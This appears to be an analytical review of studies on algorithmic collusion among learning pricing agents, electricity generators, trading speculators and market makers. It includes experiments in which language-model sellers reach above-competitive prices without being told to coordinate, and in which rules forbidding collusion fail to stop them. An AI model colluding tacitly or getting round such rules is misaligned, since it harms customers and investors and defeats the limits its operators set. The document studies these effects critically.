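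Frick ran 100 simulations of 50,000 periods each, which would be just under six years at one price per hour. The final profit index averaged about 0.30 and ranged from 0.10 to 0.60. That average is not very high, since Frick calculated that firms pricing at random would score 0.40.

In 36 per cent of the tests, a forced one-period price cut was unprofitable. In these cases, the rival cut its price too, and then both prices gradually rose again. When Frick repeated these unprofitable cuts for five periods, 83 per cent were still unprofitable. Where a cut was profitable, the gain was usually only a few hundredths of a per cent.

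The 36 per cent figure may overstate how often agents learned to punish price cuts, because the share was even higher, at 41 per cent, after only 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the competitive level. At a competitive equilibrium, an agent gains nothing by changing its price, even if nobody retaliates. An unprofitable cut is therefore evidence of punishment only if prices are high and the rival responds. Frick's simulations show that learning agents can develop such punishments in a fraction of the time Q-learning needs, but not that they usually do.

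Frick also tried proximal policy optimisation, a training method common in market simulators. It reached a profit index above 0.80 in about 5,000 periods, but by charging high prices whatever its rival did. A trading simulation that uses this method could therefore produce large profits quickly without any threat of retaliation.

### Electricity generators

*AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) studies a market in which competitors can't see one another's bids. Four generators submit bids, and the grid operator chooses the cheapest combination that the power lines can carry. Each generator sees its own output, its own profit and the price at every location. The researchers trained the generators in 18 versions of this market, varying whether the line limits were binding, how high demand was (three levels) and how much costs differed (three levels).

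When the lines had spare capacity, prices were generally only modestly above the level they would reach if every generator bid its true costs. They were much higher when lines reached their limits, especially if demand was high and generators had similar costs. This could happen without collusion, because a local generator can charge more when a full line prevents distant generators from sending more power to its customers.

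To separate the two explanations, the researchers tested three of the markets with binding limits. They forced one generator to bid for the highest immediate profit and watched the others. In both low-demand markets, rivals lowered their bids, which reduced the deviating generator's profit, and then returned to their earlier behaviour. In the medium-demand market, the rivals hardly reacted and the generator kept its gain. The researchers attribute the high prices there to market power.

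The researchers then retrained the generators with very little memory and almost no concern for future profits. Bids did not consistently fall, but the retaliation in the two low-demand markets disappeared. Because prices could stay high without retaliation, it is unclear how much the collusion added to what customers paid. It is also unclear whether binding limits make collusion itself more likely, because the researchers didn't run these tests on any market without them. The training method may also have helped the generators collude, since it used information about the whole market that real competitors would not share.

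### Language models as sellers

A language model can start setting prices as soon as it has written instructions, so the long training period is no longer an obstacle. Lee describes a 2024 experiment by Fish and colleagues in which two GPT-4 sellers played Calvano's pricing game for 300 periods, with instructions to maximise long-run profit. They quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of the instructions affected how far prices rose, and the models' written plans mentioned a wish to avoid price wars.

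Lee expanded the market to four sellers and used the cheapest model from each of four providers. The sellers could not communicate, and their instructions did not mention coordination. The table shows averages over the last 50 of 200 periods, from 20 runs of each market. The competitive price was 1.33 and the price that maximised joint profit was 2.05.

| Sellers | Profit index | Price |
|---|---|---|
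| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 |

GPT's sellers usually raised prices so far that customers stopped buying, so GPT's negative score doesn't mean that they competed. Mixing models had no consistent effect. The average index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in the others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

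The high prices in these markets don't seem to depend on sellers reliably punishing rivals who undercut them. After the first 30 periods, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini sellers cut their own prices only 22 per cent of the time and Claude sellers 18 per cent. Gemini sellers always opened at 3.00 and Claude sellers at 2.50, so prices started above the most profitable level and then fell. In mixed markets, DeepSeek earned the most and GPT the least. Gemini did the most to keep prices high, but it earned less than Claude or DeepSeek because both charged slightly less.

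Other experiments used different kinds of markets. Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied language models in double auctions, where buyers and sellers both name prices, as they do in an order book. They found that sellers colluded more when they could message one another. Lee also cites 2026 experiments by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which pairs of sellers chose quantities rather than prices. Pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Instructions forbidding collusion did not reduce it, but an outside enforcement mechanism did.

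## Do learning speculators with private information collude?

In the pricing experiments, each seller could see its rival's price. Speculators on an exchange usually see only the market price, which reflects everyone's orders, so they cannot easily tell whether a rival has started trading more aggressively. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulated this situation with Q-learning traders that know what an asset is worth. The traders earned profits above the competitive level in both quiet and noisy markets, but punished aggressive trading only in quiet ones.

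The latest version is a July 2025 working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. In August 2026, Dou's website still listed it as a "revise and resubmit" at the *American Economic Review*, meaning the journal had asked for changes but had not accepted it.

### The Kyle model

The simulation extends economist Albert Kyle's 1985 model. An informed trader knows the asset's true value, v, while everyone else knows only its average value, m. Noise traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, such as needing cash. A market maker sees the total order but not who sent it, then sets the price and takes the other side of the trade.

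If the informed trader orders x shares and the noise traders order u, the market maker sees y = x + u. A large buy order may mean good news, so it sets

price = m + λy

where λ is the price impact of each share. The informed trader's expected profit is (v − m − λx) × x, which is highest at x = (v − m) / (2λ). It therefore stops buying when its own orders have moved the price halfway to the true value, because further purchases would make all its shares more expensive.

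The market maker chooses λ so that the price equals the asset's expected value given the total order. If the informed trader orders χ shares for every dollar between v and m, this requires

λ = χσᵥ² / (χ²σᵥ² + σᵤ²)

where σᵥ and σᵤ are the standard deviations of the value and of the noise orders. Both conditions hold only if χ = σᵤ / σᵥ, so the informed trader's typical order is exactly as large as the typical noise order. If noise traders halve their orders, the informed trader has less to hide behind and halves its own.

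For example, let m be $100, σᵥ $10 and σᵤ 1,000 shares. The informed trader then orders 100 shares per dollar, and λ is half a cent per share. If the asset is worth $112, the trader buys 1,200 shares at an average price of $106 and makes $7,200.

### Several speculators and less attentive investors

Dou and colleagues put several informed speculators in the market, two in the main experiments. They also repeat the trading, with a new asset each period whose value becomes known at the end, like an option about to expire. Finally, they add "information-insensitive" investors, who buy when the price is below m and sell when it is above, without considering whether the price reflects news. Pension funds hedging short-term risks and retail investors following chart patterns might behave like this. Together, the information-insensitive investors buy ξ × (m − price) shares, so ξ measures their presence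 in the market.

The market maker now dislikes holding inventory as well as setting a wrong price, and θ is the weight it gives to pricing errors. Its best price is a weighted average:

price = w × (m + y/ξ) + (1 − w) × expected value given y, with w = ξ² / (ξ² + θ)

At the first of these two prices, the information-insensitive investors absorb the whole order and the market maker holds nothing. The second is Kyle's price. When ξ is large, the price depends almost entirely on how many shares people order and hardly at all on the information in those orders. Economists call this low price efficiency.

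Two speculators in such a market face a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose, as an illustration, that m is $100, v is $112 and every 1,000 shares ordered raise the price by $1. Ignoring noise, the profits are:

| | B orders 4,000 | B orders 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **A orders 4,000** | A $16,000, B $16,000 | A $20,000, B $15,000 |
| **A orders 3,000** | A $15,000, B $20,000 | A $18,000, B $18,000 |

In the one-shot Nash equilibrium, each speculator orders 4,000 shares, but their joint profit is highest when each orders 3,000. The smaller orders push the price up to only $106 instead of $108, so the speculators earn $6 a share instead of $4, which more than makes up for trading fewer shares. Neither will cut its order alone, because it would lose all the profit on the shares it gave up, while its rival would share the benefit of the lower price.

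Even perfect collusion raises profits by only 12.5 per cent here. At a profit index of 0.75, each speculator orders 3,500 shares and earns $17,500, about 9 per cent above the competitive level.

### How the speculators learn

Each speculator's state consists of the last period's price, the last asset's value and the current asset's value. Comparing the first two shows how strongly the price reacted to the news. With 31 possible prices, 10 values and 15 order sizes, the Q-table has 46,500 entries. The discount factor is 0.95 and the learning rate 0.01. Each period runs as follows:

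1. Each speculator sees the asset's value and chooses an order. It chooses at random with probability exp(−0.0000005n), where n is the number of times that value has come up before.
2. The simulator draws the noise order.
3. The market maker uses the last 10,000 periods to estimate what the total order implies about the asset's value and how the information-insensitive investors will respond. It then sets the price.
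4. Those investors trade, and each speculator earns its order × (value − price).
5. A new asset arrives, and each speculator updates the table entry it has just used.

Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting. Each session ended once no speculator's strategy had changed for a million periods, which took between 20 million and 50 billion periods. In the main experiments, ξ is 500, θ is 0.1, and the standard deviation of the noise orders is either 0.1 or 100. For comparison, the speculators' typical combined order under competition would be about 310, according to the model's formulas.

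The speculators choose from a narrow menu of order sizes, from just below the order that maximises joint profit to just above the competitive order (2,900 to 4,100 shares in the illustration). By the same formulas, two speculators that chose from this menu at random would have a profit index of about 0.68. A high index is therefore weak evidence that the speculators have learned restraint, and how they react to each other matters more.

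### Price-trigger strategies

In 1984, Edward Green and Robert Porter described how firms could collude when they see the market price but not what their rivals do. A bad price might mean that a rival cheated, or it might be bad luck. Under a price-trigger strategy, the firms hold back as long as the price stays within a certain limit and compete for a while whenever it crosses that limit, without trying to find out why it did.

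When speculators have good news, a price that rises too far is a sign that one of them may have placed a larger order. In the illustration, the price is about $106 if both order 3,000 shares and $107 if one of them switches to 4,000. The other speculator can infer the larger order from a price of $107 if noise orders usually move the price by a cent, but can infer almost nothing if they usually move it by $10.

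The limit also has to be tight enough that noise sometimes triggers a punishment when nobody has cheated, because a limit that noise never crossed would also miss real deviations. In the theoretical strategy that Dou and colleagues fitted to their simulations, noise alone would cross the limit about once in 420 periods.

They prove that price-trigger collusion is impossible if noise is high or if ξ is small relative to θ. The example shows why the first condition holds. The second follows from Kyle's result that informed traders shrink their orders to hide among the noise. If the market maker prices efficiently, less noise means smaller informed orders, so the price still reveals little about what rivals did. Low noise helps speculators monitor each other only if they can place large orders without revealing what they know.

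In the simulations with high ξ and low noise, the profit index averaged about 0.75, and profits were about 10 per cent above the competitive level. Three tests point to price-trigger strategies:

- **Extra noise.** The researchers added a noise order that moved the price against the speculators. When it was 0.25 per cent of a speculator's typical order, there was no reaction. At 2.5, 11.5 and 15 per cent, both speculators traded more aggressively in the next period, by similar amounts in all three cases, and slightly more aggressively than usual in the period after that.
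- **An imposed deviation.** When the researchers forced one speculator to trade more in a single period, it gained and its rival lost. Both then traded aggressively and earned less than usual.
- **No memory of the price.** When the researchers removed the last price from the state, the profit index fell to zero.

The last result is the most convincing. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso showed that prices can drop and recover after a forced deviation even when programs have learned nothing, but such programs would not start competing just because they could no longer see the last price. The strategies are not a strict equilibrium, but Dou and colleagues describe them as approximately one, in that no small change of strategy would raise profits.

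The programs reach this pattern without inferring that a high price means somebody cheated. Early on, while rivals choose at random, large orders earn the most, so both speculators favour them when they start relying on their estimates. Prices then react strongly to news, profits fall, and the estimated value of large orders declines in every state. In states where the last price moved only moderately, it eventually drops below the estimate for small orders. Both speculators then switch to small orders in those states, which produces another moderate price and reinforces the choice. After a strong price move, large orders still have the highest estimate, so the speculators place them, which works as a punishment. The players in Bertrand and colleagues' proof reach cooperation in a similar way.

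Dou and colleagues also tested a market with ξ = 5 and found no response to a forced deviation at either noise level. They take this as evidence that efficient pricing prevents price-trigger collusion. However, with θ = 0.1, their pricing formula still gives w = 25 / 25.1, so the Kyle price has a weight of only 0.4 per cent. When w is this close to 1, cutting ξ from 500 to 5 has almost the same effect on learning as multiplying the noise by 100. The experiment is therefore mostly another test of high noise, and the case for the second condition depends on the proof.

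### Over-pruning bias

When the noise orders had a standard deviation of 100, the speculators did not respond to the extra noise or the forced deviation, but still earned supra-competitive profits. Dou and colleagues attribute this to over-pruning bias, a learner's tendency to drop a good but volatile strategy after a few bad draws, which they called self-confirming bias in an earlier draft.

This example uses invented numbers and ignores future rewards. A speculator with a learning rate of 0.2 values a bold strategy at 10 and a cautious one at 8, and both estimates are correct on average. One day, noise traders buy heavily at the same time as the speculator, the price jumps, and the bold strategy loses 10. The speculator's new estimate for the bold strategy is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6. This is below 8, so it switches to the cautious strategy. The estimate stays at 6 unless the speculator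 tries the bold strategy again at random.

Good luck has only a temporary effect. If the bold strategy had earned 30, its estimate would have risen to 14. The speculator would have kept using it, and average results of 10 would have lowered the estimate to 13.2, then 12.6, and eventually to about 10. But an underestimate can last, because the speculator stops using the strategy and gets no new results to correct it.

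This asymmetry affects large orders most. A noise order changes a speculator's profit by λ × noise order × own order, so the profit swings are a third larger when the speculator orders 4,000 shares than when it orders 3,000. Learners therefore tend to abandon large orders and behave as if they disliked risk, even though their reward is just profit.

This caution is a mistake for each speculator. If B orders 3,000 shares, A could raise its profit from $18,000 to $20,000 by ordering 4,000. But when both make the same mistake, both earn more than the competitive $16,000. In theory, this corresponds to an experience-based equilibrium, in which each trader's estimates are accurate for the actions it takes but may be wrong for those it has stopped trying. Dou and colleagues prove that collusive equilibria of this kind exist at every level of noise and of ξ. In one version, each trader acts as if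 it paid a penalty of (ς/2) × χ² × σᵤ², where ς measures its bias. The proof assumes that traders have this bias, so only the simulations can show that they acquire it.

The learning rate, α, largely determines how strong the bias is. If the average reward is stable, an estimate keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of √(α / (2 − α)) times that of the reward. The ratio is 23 per cent when α is 0.1, 7 per cent when it is 0.01 and 2 per cent when it is 0.001. In a March 2025 draft, Dou and colleagues report profit indices for the noisy market of 0.8 to 0.9, 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.1 to 0.2 at these three learning rates, respectively.

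The results at a learning rate of 0.01, the main setting, are no better than random choice from the menu would produce, so we can't tell from them whether the learners are systematically cautious or have failed to learn. The results at 0.1 are better evidence of caution. Those at 0.001 show that slower, more accurate learners come close to competing. The July version calls over-pruning a generic feature of reinforcement learning. That may be true of the mechanism, but its effect on profits depends heavily on the learning rate, which the programmer chooses.

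### Noise, patience and the number of traders

As noise rises, the profit index first falls and then rises again. Price-trigger strategies dominate when the standard deviation of the noise orders is below about 3, and over-pruning dominates above about 20. The two mechanisms respond differently to changes in the market:

| Change | Price-trigger strategies | Over-pruning bias |
|---|---|---|
| More noise | Index falls | Index rises |
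| More patience (higher discount factor) | Index rises | Little effect |
| More speculators | Index falls, from four speculators upwards | Index falls |
| Higher learning rate | Depends on how long the speculators explore | Index rises |

The first two rows support the claim that there are two mechanisms. A threat of future punishment should matter more to a patient trader and work less well when noise hides deviations, but neither should be true of a learning error. The last row comes from the March draft, where the index in the quiet market ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 and was highest when a higher learning rate was combined with a shorter exploration period.

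With either mechanism, more collusion went with less informative prices, lower liquidity and more mispricing. Dou and colleagues measure informativeness by the variance of the speculators' combined orders divided by the variance of the noise orders. Mispricing is the average gap between price and true value. Liquidity is high if a noise order barely changes the market maker's inventory. The model's formulas indicate the size of these effects for the illustration:

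| | Competition | Index of 0.75 | Joint maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order per speculator | 4,000 | 3,500 | 3,000 |
| Mispricing | $4 | $5 | $6 |
| Informativeness, relative to competition | 100% | 77% | 56% |
| Liquidity, relative to competition | 100% | about 70% | about 50% |

These proportions are similar in both regimes, but the levels of informativeness differ. At an index of 0.75, the variance of the speculators' orders would be about 7.5 million times that of the noise in the quiet market and 7.5 times in the noisy one. The drop in liquidity matters little because, with ξ = 500, the market maker holds almost no inventory whether or not the speculators collude, and an extra share moves the price by about the same amount either way.

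Each speculator earned about 54 per period in both markets. In the quiet market, the information-insensitive investors lost 108 and noise traders roughly broke even. In the noisy market, the information-insensitive investors lost 88 and noise traders lost 20. When the researchers raised the standard deviation of the noise to 250, noise traders lost 125 and the information-insensitive investors gained 16.

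Most of these losses would occur without collusion, because the speculators know more than everyone else. According to the formulas, their competitive profit would be about 49 each, so collusion accounts for only about 10 of the 108. In this model, the profit from collusion comes from the information-insensitive investors, even in the market where those investors make money, because a noise trader's average loss is close to σᵤ²/ξ whatever the speculators do. In an interview, Wharton's *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, Dou and Goldstein instead describe noise traders as the main source of collusive profits in very noisy markets and suggest that regulators could use such findings to decide whom to protect.

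### Is it collusion?

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the financial writer Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion", asking, "How can you have secret agreements without agreements?" He counts 322 uses of the word and its variants in the Wharton paper's 44 pages, although the abstract rules out any agreement, communication or intent.

Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour. Traders collude if they earn more than in the one-shot Nash equilibrium and if each could gain in the short term by deviating, at the others' expense. This definition is wider than Harrington's, which also requires punishment. The price-trigger results nearly meet Harrington's definition, but the over-pruning results don't. Dou and colleagues accept that Calvano's team might not call the over-pruning results collusion either.

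Brown's objection is therefore strongest against over-pruning and weaker against price triggers, which fit the usual meaning of tacit collusion. Under the wider definition, two timid human beginners who both traded too little would be colluding, even if neither had thought about the other. Dropping the word "collusion" would not alter the effect on other investors, but it could affect the choice of remedy. For instance, limiting the programs' memory might stop them from punishing each other, but Dou and colleagues warn that it could make over-pruning worse.

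When discussing the paper at a workshop, Hao Yang of the Swiss Finance Institute asked whether firms would really train programs for so long, whether they would have enough data, and what would happen when market conditions changed. At one asset per second, even the shortest sessions would take more than three years of trading days, so firms would have to train the programs in a simulator. Dou and colleagues reply that hedge funds often train execution programs this way.

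Yang also questioned whether the programs had "truly learned" the principles of economic theory or only behaved as if they had. The difference matters most when the programs meet a rival they have not trained with, as in the pricing experiments. He was more confident that Q-learners are cautious, a finding other studies support. In his own work on currency crises, speculators using Q-learning attacked a currency less often, which prevented some crises.

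### Identical programs and the incentive to switch

In the main experiments, both speculators use the same algorithm with the same settings. Dou and Goldstein say that this helps collusion but isn't necessary. In the March draft's quiet market, a speculator with a learning rate of 0.01 and one with a rate of 0.1 both had an index of about 0.7. This is good evidence that the settings don't have to match exactly, but both speculators were still Q-learners that had the same information and were trained together.

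Pricing experiments suggest that larger differences between learners matter more. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that two patient language-model sellers began sustained collusion after 195 rounds on average, whereas a language model paired with a Q-learner never did. Carissimo and Nax (2025) argue that pricing algorithms usually collude only if their settings match so closely that their designers would have to explicitly agree on them.

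Traders might also have similar programs because they buy from the same supplier or build on the same underlying model. Aldridge points out that such programs may make the same errors, and that a market able to cope with random errors may not cope with correlated ones. Over-pruning is an error of this kind, since it raises profits only if rivals over-prune too.

This raises the question of why a speculator wouldn't switch to a more accurate program. The March draft gives the profit indices for different combinations of learning rates in the noisy market:

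| | B uses 0.1 | B uses 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses 0.1** | A 0.8, B 0.8 | A 0.1, B 1.2 |
| **A uses 0.001** | A 1.2, B 0.1 | A 0.2, B 0.2 |

(An index above 1 means that a speculator earns more than its share of the joint maximum, at its rival's expense.) Dou and colleagues argue that traders may settle on basic programs because upgrading would prompt rivals to upgrade too, which would lower everyone's profits. They tested this by adding a second layer of Q-learning that chose the learning rate, and found that the speculators could coordinate on high rates, which make learning inaccurate.

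However, the table is another prisoner's dilemma. Whatever B does, A earns more with the accurate program, so both keep the basic one only if they expect an upgrade to provoke a response. By the calculation used earlier for market makers, a threat of permanent retaliation deters an upgrade if the discount factor is at least (1.2 − 0.8) / (1.2 − 0.2) = 0.4. But a period is now the time a rival needs to notice the change and retrain its own program. Learning rates are private, and in a noisy market a fall in profits could easily look like bad luck, so a firm might expect an upgrade to go unnoticed for a long time.

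The gain from switching is also small. In the earlier illustration, a rise in the index from 0.8 to 1.2 would increase a speculator's profit from $17,600 to $18,400, less than 5 per cent. Firms might decide that this doesn't justify the extra computing time and keep using the basic programs, without any coordination.

How far this applies to real trading firms depends on which algorithms they use. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* finds no evidence that Q-learning is widespread even in ordinary pricing. In slides for a European Central Bank forum, Goldstein (2026) argues that experiments on algorithms generalise better than laboratory experiments on people. This is plausible when researchers test the same programs that firms use, but less so when a simple Q-table stands in for unknown trading software. Dou and colleagues present their study as a proof of concept.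 They have since turned to agents that plan ahead (Dou, 2026, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*).

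## Do competing market makers learn to keep spreads wide?

Unlike informed speculators, who profit from what they know, market makers have to trade with people who may know more than they do. In most of the simulations below, learning market makers quote wider spreads than the study's competitive benchmark. But most of these market makers could not have noticed or punished a rival that undercut them, and at least one of the benchmarks is questionable.

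### What a spread has to cover

The standard account of adverse selection is a 1985 model by Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom. As Aldridge summarises it, a competitive market maker sets its quotes knowing that some clients are better informed. Suppose a share is equally likely to be worth $90 or $110. One client in five knows which, and the rest buy or sell at random. If the share is worth $110, the informed 20 per cent and half of the others buy, which makes 60 per cent of all clients. If it is worth $90, only 40 per cent buy. A buy order therefore implies a 60 per cent chance that the share is worth $110, which gives an average value of 0.6 × 110 + 0.4 × 90 = $102. The market maker breaks even by selling at $102 and, by the same reasoning, buying at $98. If two clients in five are informed, the break-even spread doubles from $4 to $8.

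Onger and Foscari (2026), in *Equilibria and Learning in Competitive Market Making*, study the extreme case in which every trader knows the value and has to trade. The trader buys if the value is above the mid price and sells if it is below. Competition pushes the expected profit on each side to zero, so

ask = average value when the value is above the mid price

bid = average value when the value is below the mid price

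If the value is equally likely to be anywhere between $90 and $110, the competitive ask is $105 and the bid is $95. If the range widens to $80–$120, they become $110 and $90. Onger and Foscari prove that when a distribution stretches in this way, the competitive spread grows in proportion to its standard deviation. Spreads can therefore double in a volatile market without collusion or any increase in the share of informed traders.

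The spread also has to cover inventory risk. Cont and Xiong (2023), in *Dynamics of market making algorithms in dealer markets*, charge each dealer a running cost of 0.005 times the square of its inventory, so the first unit adds 0.005 and the fifth adds 0.045. A dealer that has bought too much therefore lowers both its quotes to attract buyers and discourage sellers. With five or ten dealers, those at their inventory limit sold below the market price even in the competitive equilibrium.

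### Undercutting a rival that quotes at random

Han's market makers face inventory costs but no informed traders. Each chooses a quote with probability proportional to exp(Q / λ), where Q is the quote's estimated value and λ is the temperature. If two quotes have estimated values of 0.4 and 0.3, a market maker picks the first 2.7 times as often as the second at λ = 0.1, and about 22,000 times as often at λ = 0.01.

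In one example without inventory costs, two market makers each quote at one of ten distances from the mid price, from 0.1 to 1.0. The only equilibrium is for both to quote at 0.1. At λ = 0.1, each chose 0.1 only 9 per cent of the time and chose 0.3 most often, 17 per cent of the time.

A market maker has good reason to quote widely while its rival is partly random. Against a rival that picks all ten quotes equally often, quoting 0.1 earns about 0.095 per period and quoting 0.5 earns about 0.275, if we ignore the investors that wide quotes deter. Han's probabilities imply that the lower of the two quotes averages about 0.32, which is much closer to the 0.385 expected from two market makers choosing entirely at random than to the competitive 0.1.

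In another example, with four possible quote distances on each side and an inventory cost, lowering λ from 0.1 to 0.01 raised the probability of choosing the narrowest quotes on both sides from 8 to 99.6 per cent. The outcome also depended on the starting estimates. In the prisoner's dilemma with quotes of 0.41 and 0.8, eight of ten runs at λ = 0.01 ended at 0.41 when all estimates started at zero, but eight of ten ended at 0.8 when the estimate for 0.8 started 0.02 higher.

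The effect of inventory costs depended on the game. They made unequal buying and selling quotes less attractive, which strengthened whichever balanced pair was already more popular. This favored the wide pair when wide quotes were a one-shot equilibrium and the narrow pair in the prisoner's dilemma.

Han also tested market makers that remember everyone's last quotes. With a discount factor of 0.9, they earned 0.112 per period, compared with 0.100 for short-sighted ones. The threat of retaliation could explain this, but Han did not test for it by forcing one market maker to deviate. Patient market makers without memory also traded less, at 1.35 orders per period instead of 2.0, and earned only 0.093. They could not have been responding to threats because they did not remember past quotes, so at least some of the wider quoting came from how they learned.

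### Dealers that see only their own inventory

Cont and Xiong simulate a market in which clients ask every dealer for a quote. A better quote is more likely to win the trade, but it isn't certain to win. Each dealer sees only its own inventory, quotes and profits. It trains one neural network to set quotes and another to estimate how much those quotes will earn. Each of the 100 runs covers 250,000 client requests.

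Cont and Xiong compared the results with a Nash equilibrium and with a cartel whose members share information about their inventories and maximise their joint profit. Two learning dealers quoted wider spreads than in the Nash equilibrium at every inventory level, and earned more. At most inventory levels, their spreads were even wider than the cartel's. The researchers call this tacit collusion, using a definition that refers only to prices.

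Quotes above the cartel level are a reason to doubt the result, because both dealers could gain by charging less. The high quotes may arise because clients can reject every quote in the benchmarks, whereas in training one dealer always wins the client, however wide the quotes are. In the benchmarks' formula, if both dealers quote 1 basis point (a hundredth of a per cent) from the market price, there is only a 17 per cent chance that either one trades.

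The effect could be large. A rough calculation from the paper's formulas, ignoring inventory, puts the competitive quote about 0.7 basis points from the market price when clients can walk away, and the cartel's about 0.8. When clients cannot walk away, the competitive quote rises to between 1.1 and 1.2 basis points. Dealers that competed perfectly in the training market would therefore probably have exceeded both benchmarks too.

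The dealers' starting point may also have contributed to the wide spreads. Cont and Xiong first trained every dealer to quote like a monopolist, so a dealer that had not finished learning would tend to quote too widely.

### When clients know more than the dealers

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2022) add the adverse selection missing from Han's model. Their dealers sell an asset whose payoff is either high or low. Each client values the asset at its payoff plus a personal component, such as a need to invest spare cash, and buys if the best offer is below this value.

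Suppose the asset is worth $98 or $102, and the personal component has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $3. The break-even price is then about $101.2. If the standard deviation is $5, the break-even price falls to about $100.7, because personal motives account for more of the purchases and a purchase is weaker evidence of a high payoff.

The dealers are Q-learners that keep one profit estimate for each price. For each setting, the researchers ran 10,000 experiments of 200,000 rounds and compared the final prices with the equilibrium on the same price grid. Two dealers charged more than the competitive price on average, and even the lowest final price was well above it. A single dealer, by contrast, charged less on average than the price that would have maximised its profit.

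The dealers did learn to cover their losses to informed clients. When the researchers allowed two rounds of trading in the same asset, dealers raised their price after a sale and lowered it after a round with no sale, as economic theory predicts.

More adverse selection made the dealers more competitive. When clients' personal motives became more varied, the break-even price fell but the dealers' price rose. Prices were also less competitive in the second round of trading, after the first had revealed some of the information. If real algorithms behave this way, market makers' profits after losses to informed traders should be smaller in stocks than in US government bonds, where clients have less private information. Colliard and colleagues leave that test to future work.

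These dealers cannot make threats because they do not condition their prices on earlier episodes. In a set of slides, Colliard (2025) says the game has "no room for tacit collusion" and attributes the high prices to learning in a random environment.

### Tick size and the learning rule

A market maker can undercut a rival only by a whole tick. Suppose two market makers each earn a margin of m on a one-share order and share the order equally, so each expects m / 2. Undercutting by one tick earns m − 1 tick, which is better only if m is more than two ticks. The highest margin they can sustain without threatening to retaliate against undercutting is therefore ten cents with a five-cent tick and two cents with a one-cent tick. Market makers can also increase the effective tick by avoiding some of the available prices, as investors accused NASDAQ dealers of doing in the 1990s.

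Cartea, Chang and Penalva (2022) find in *Algorithmic Collusion in Electronic Markets* that a large tick obstructs competition between learning market makers. A smaller tick lowers costs for the traders who accept their quotes, but the algorithms take longer to settle. The researchers approximate the random learning process with differential equations and prove that, in symmetric two-player games, many learning algorithms converge to Nash equilibria of the one-shot game. They describe the market makers' profits as tacit collusion, but market makers can earn one-shot equilibrium profits without punishing each other for undercutting. Where a large tick creates several equilibria, the algorithms may have reached one of the more profitable ones.

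Onger and Foscari also find that a smaller tick helps, but for a different kind of learner, one with no internal regret. A market maker has internal regret if it would have earned more by switching to some other quote every time it used a particular one. In the earlier example, when both market makers always quote 3 ticks, each earns 150 per period but would have earned 200 by quoting 2 while its rival stayed at 3, so each has a regret of 50. Onger and Foscari prove that if every market maker's average regret shrinks to zero, average market prices approach the competitive level as the tick shrinks. The proof requires a regularity condition on the distribution of the asset's value.

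The regret calculation holds the rival's past quotes fixed, so it leaves out how the rival would have responded to undercutting. Learners that use it therefore cannot keep spreads wide by mistake, as the Q-learners did, or by threatening retaliation. The result is reassuring only if real market makers use such algorithms, and Colliard and colleagues note that trading firms do not disclose theirs.

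### Does it help to add more market makers?

Colliard and colleagues found that the markup fell as they added dealers, but came close to zero only with ten, although in standard theory two are enough to eliminate it. They note a similar pattern in Brogaard and Garriott's (2019) study of Canadian stocks. The entry of high-frequency market makers narrowed spreads, but two competitors did not bring spreads down to the competitive level.

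In Cont and Xiong's simulations, quotes fell when the number of dealers rose from two to three, but did not clearly fall further with five or ten. Most quotes remained above the Nash level. The researchers suspect that the larger groups needed more training, since groups of ten lost money during most of theirs. At the upper inventory limit, two dealers sold at an average of 0.47 basis points above the market price, whereas ten sold at an average of 1.35 basis points below it.

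Han concludes from a theorem about an infinite number of market makers that adding more of them is not an efficient way to prevent cooperation. If the temperature stays fixed as the number grows, each market maker's share of an order approaches zero. All quotes then earn almost nothing, so the market makers choose among them at random and may not learn to compete. Investors would still benefit from having more market makers, because investors trade at the best quote available. With 50 market makers choosing at random among ten quotes, at least one would offer the narrowest quote 99.5 per cent of the time.

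### High prices without wide spreads

In *The Invisible Handshake*, Foscari, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2025) study a different kind of distortion. Their model has one market maker, representing everyone who supplies liquidity, and one taker, representing everyone who demands it. The maker decides how strongly purchases and sales move the price, and the taker decides how much to trade. Each trade happens at the expected next price, so the maker earns nothing on average from the trade itself.

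The maker and the taker both own shares and measure their wealth at the current market price. Suppose the maker owns 600 shares and the taker 400, and a purchase raises the price by $1. The maker's wealth rises by $600 and the taker's by $400, although nothing has happened to the company. Both therefore benefit if purchases move the price more than sales do. If purchases and sales are equally likely, and a purchase raises the price by 2 per cent while a sale lowers it by 1 per cent, the price rises relative to its fundamental value by an average of about 0.5 per cent per trade. After 100 trades, the typical overpricing is about 63 per cent.

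The paper proves that the agents reach this region in finite time under a common learning method, in which each side repeatedly adjusts its strategy in the direction that raises its expected wealth. The incentive is the same whether the agents care about immediate or long-run wealth. An earlier version had "tacit collusion" in its title, but the current one refers to "persistent overpricing", which fits better because there are no rival market makers to undercut one another and the mechanism involves no punishment.

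The gain is also only on paper. The total amounts of cash and shares never change, so the two sides cannot both turn their gains into cash by trading with each other. The model therefore shows the risk of rewarding trading programs for the market value of their holdings when their own trades move that value. It is not evidence that competing market makers keep spreads wide.

### Threats, mistakes and conflicting results

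An imposed-deviation test can reveal punishment only if the other market makers can react to the deviation. Most of these learners could not:

| Study | Learning rule | What a trained market maker can react to | Result | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han, no memory | Q-learning | Nothing | Depends on temperature and starting estimates | Impossible |
| Han, with memory | Q-learning | Everyone's last quotes | Patient market makers earn more | Possible but not tested |
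| Cont and Xiong | Neural networks | Its own inventory | Quotes above the Nash level | Impossible |
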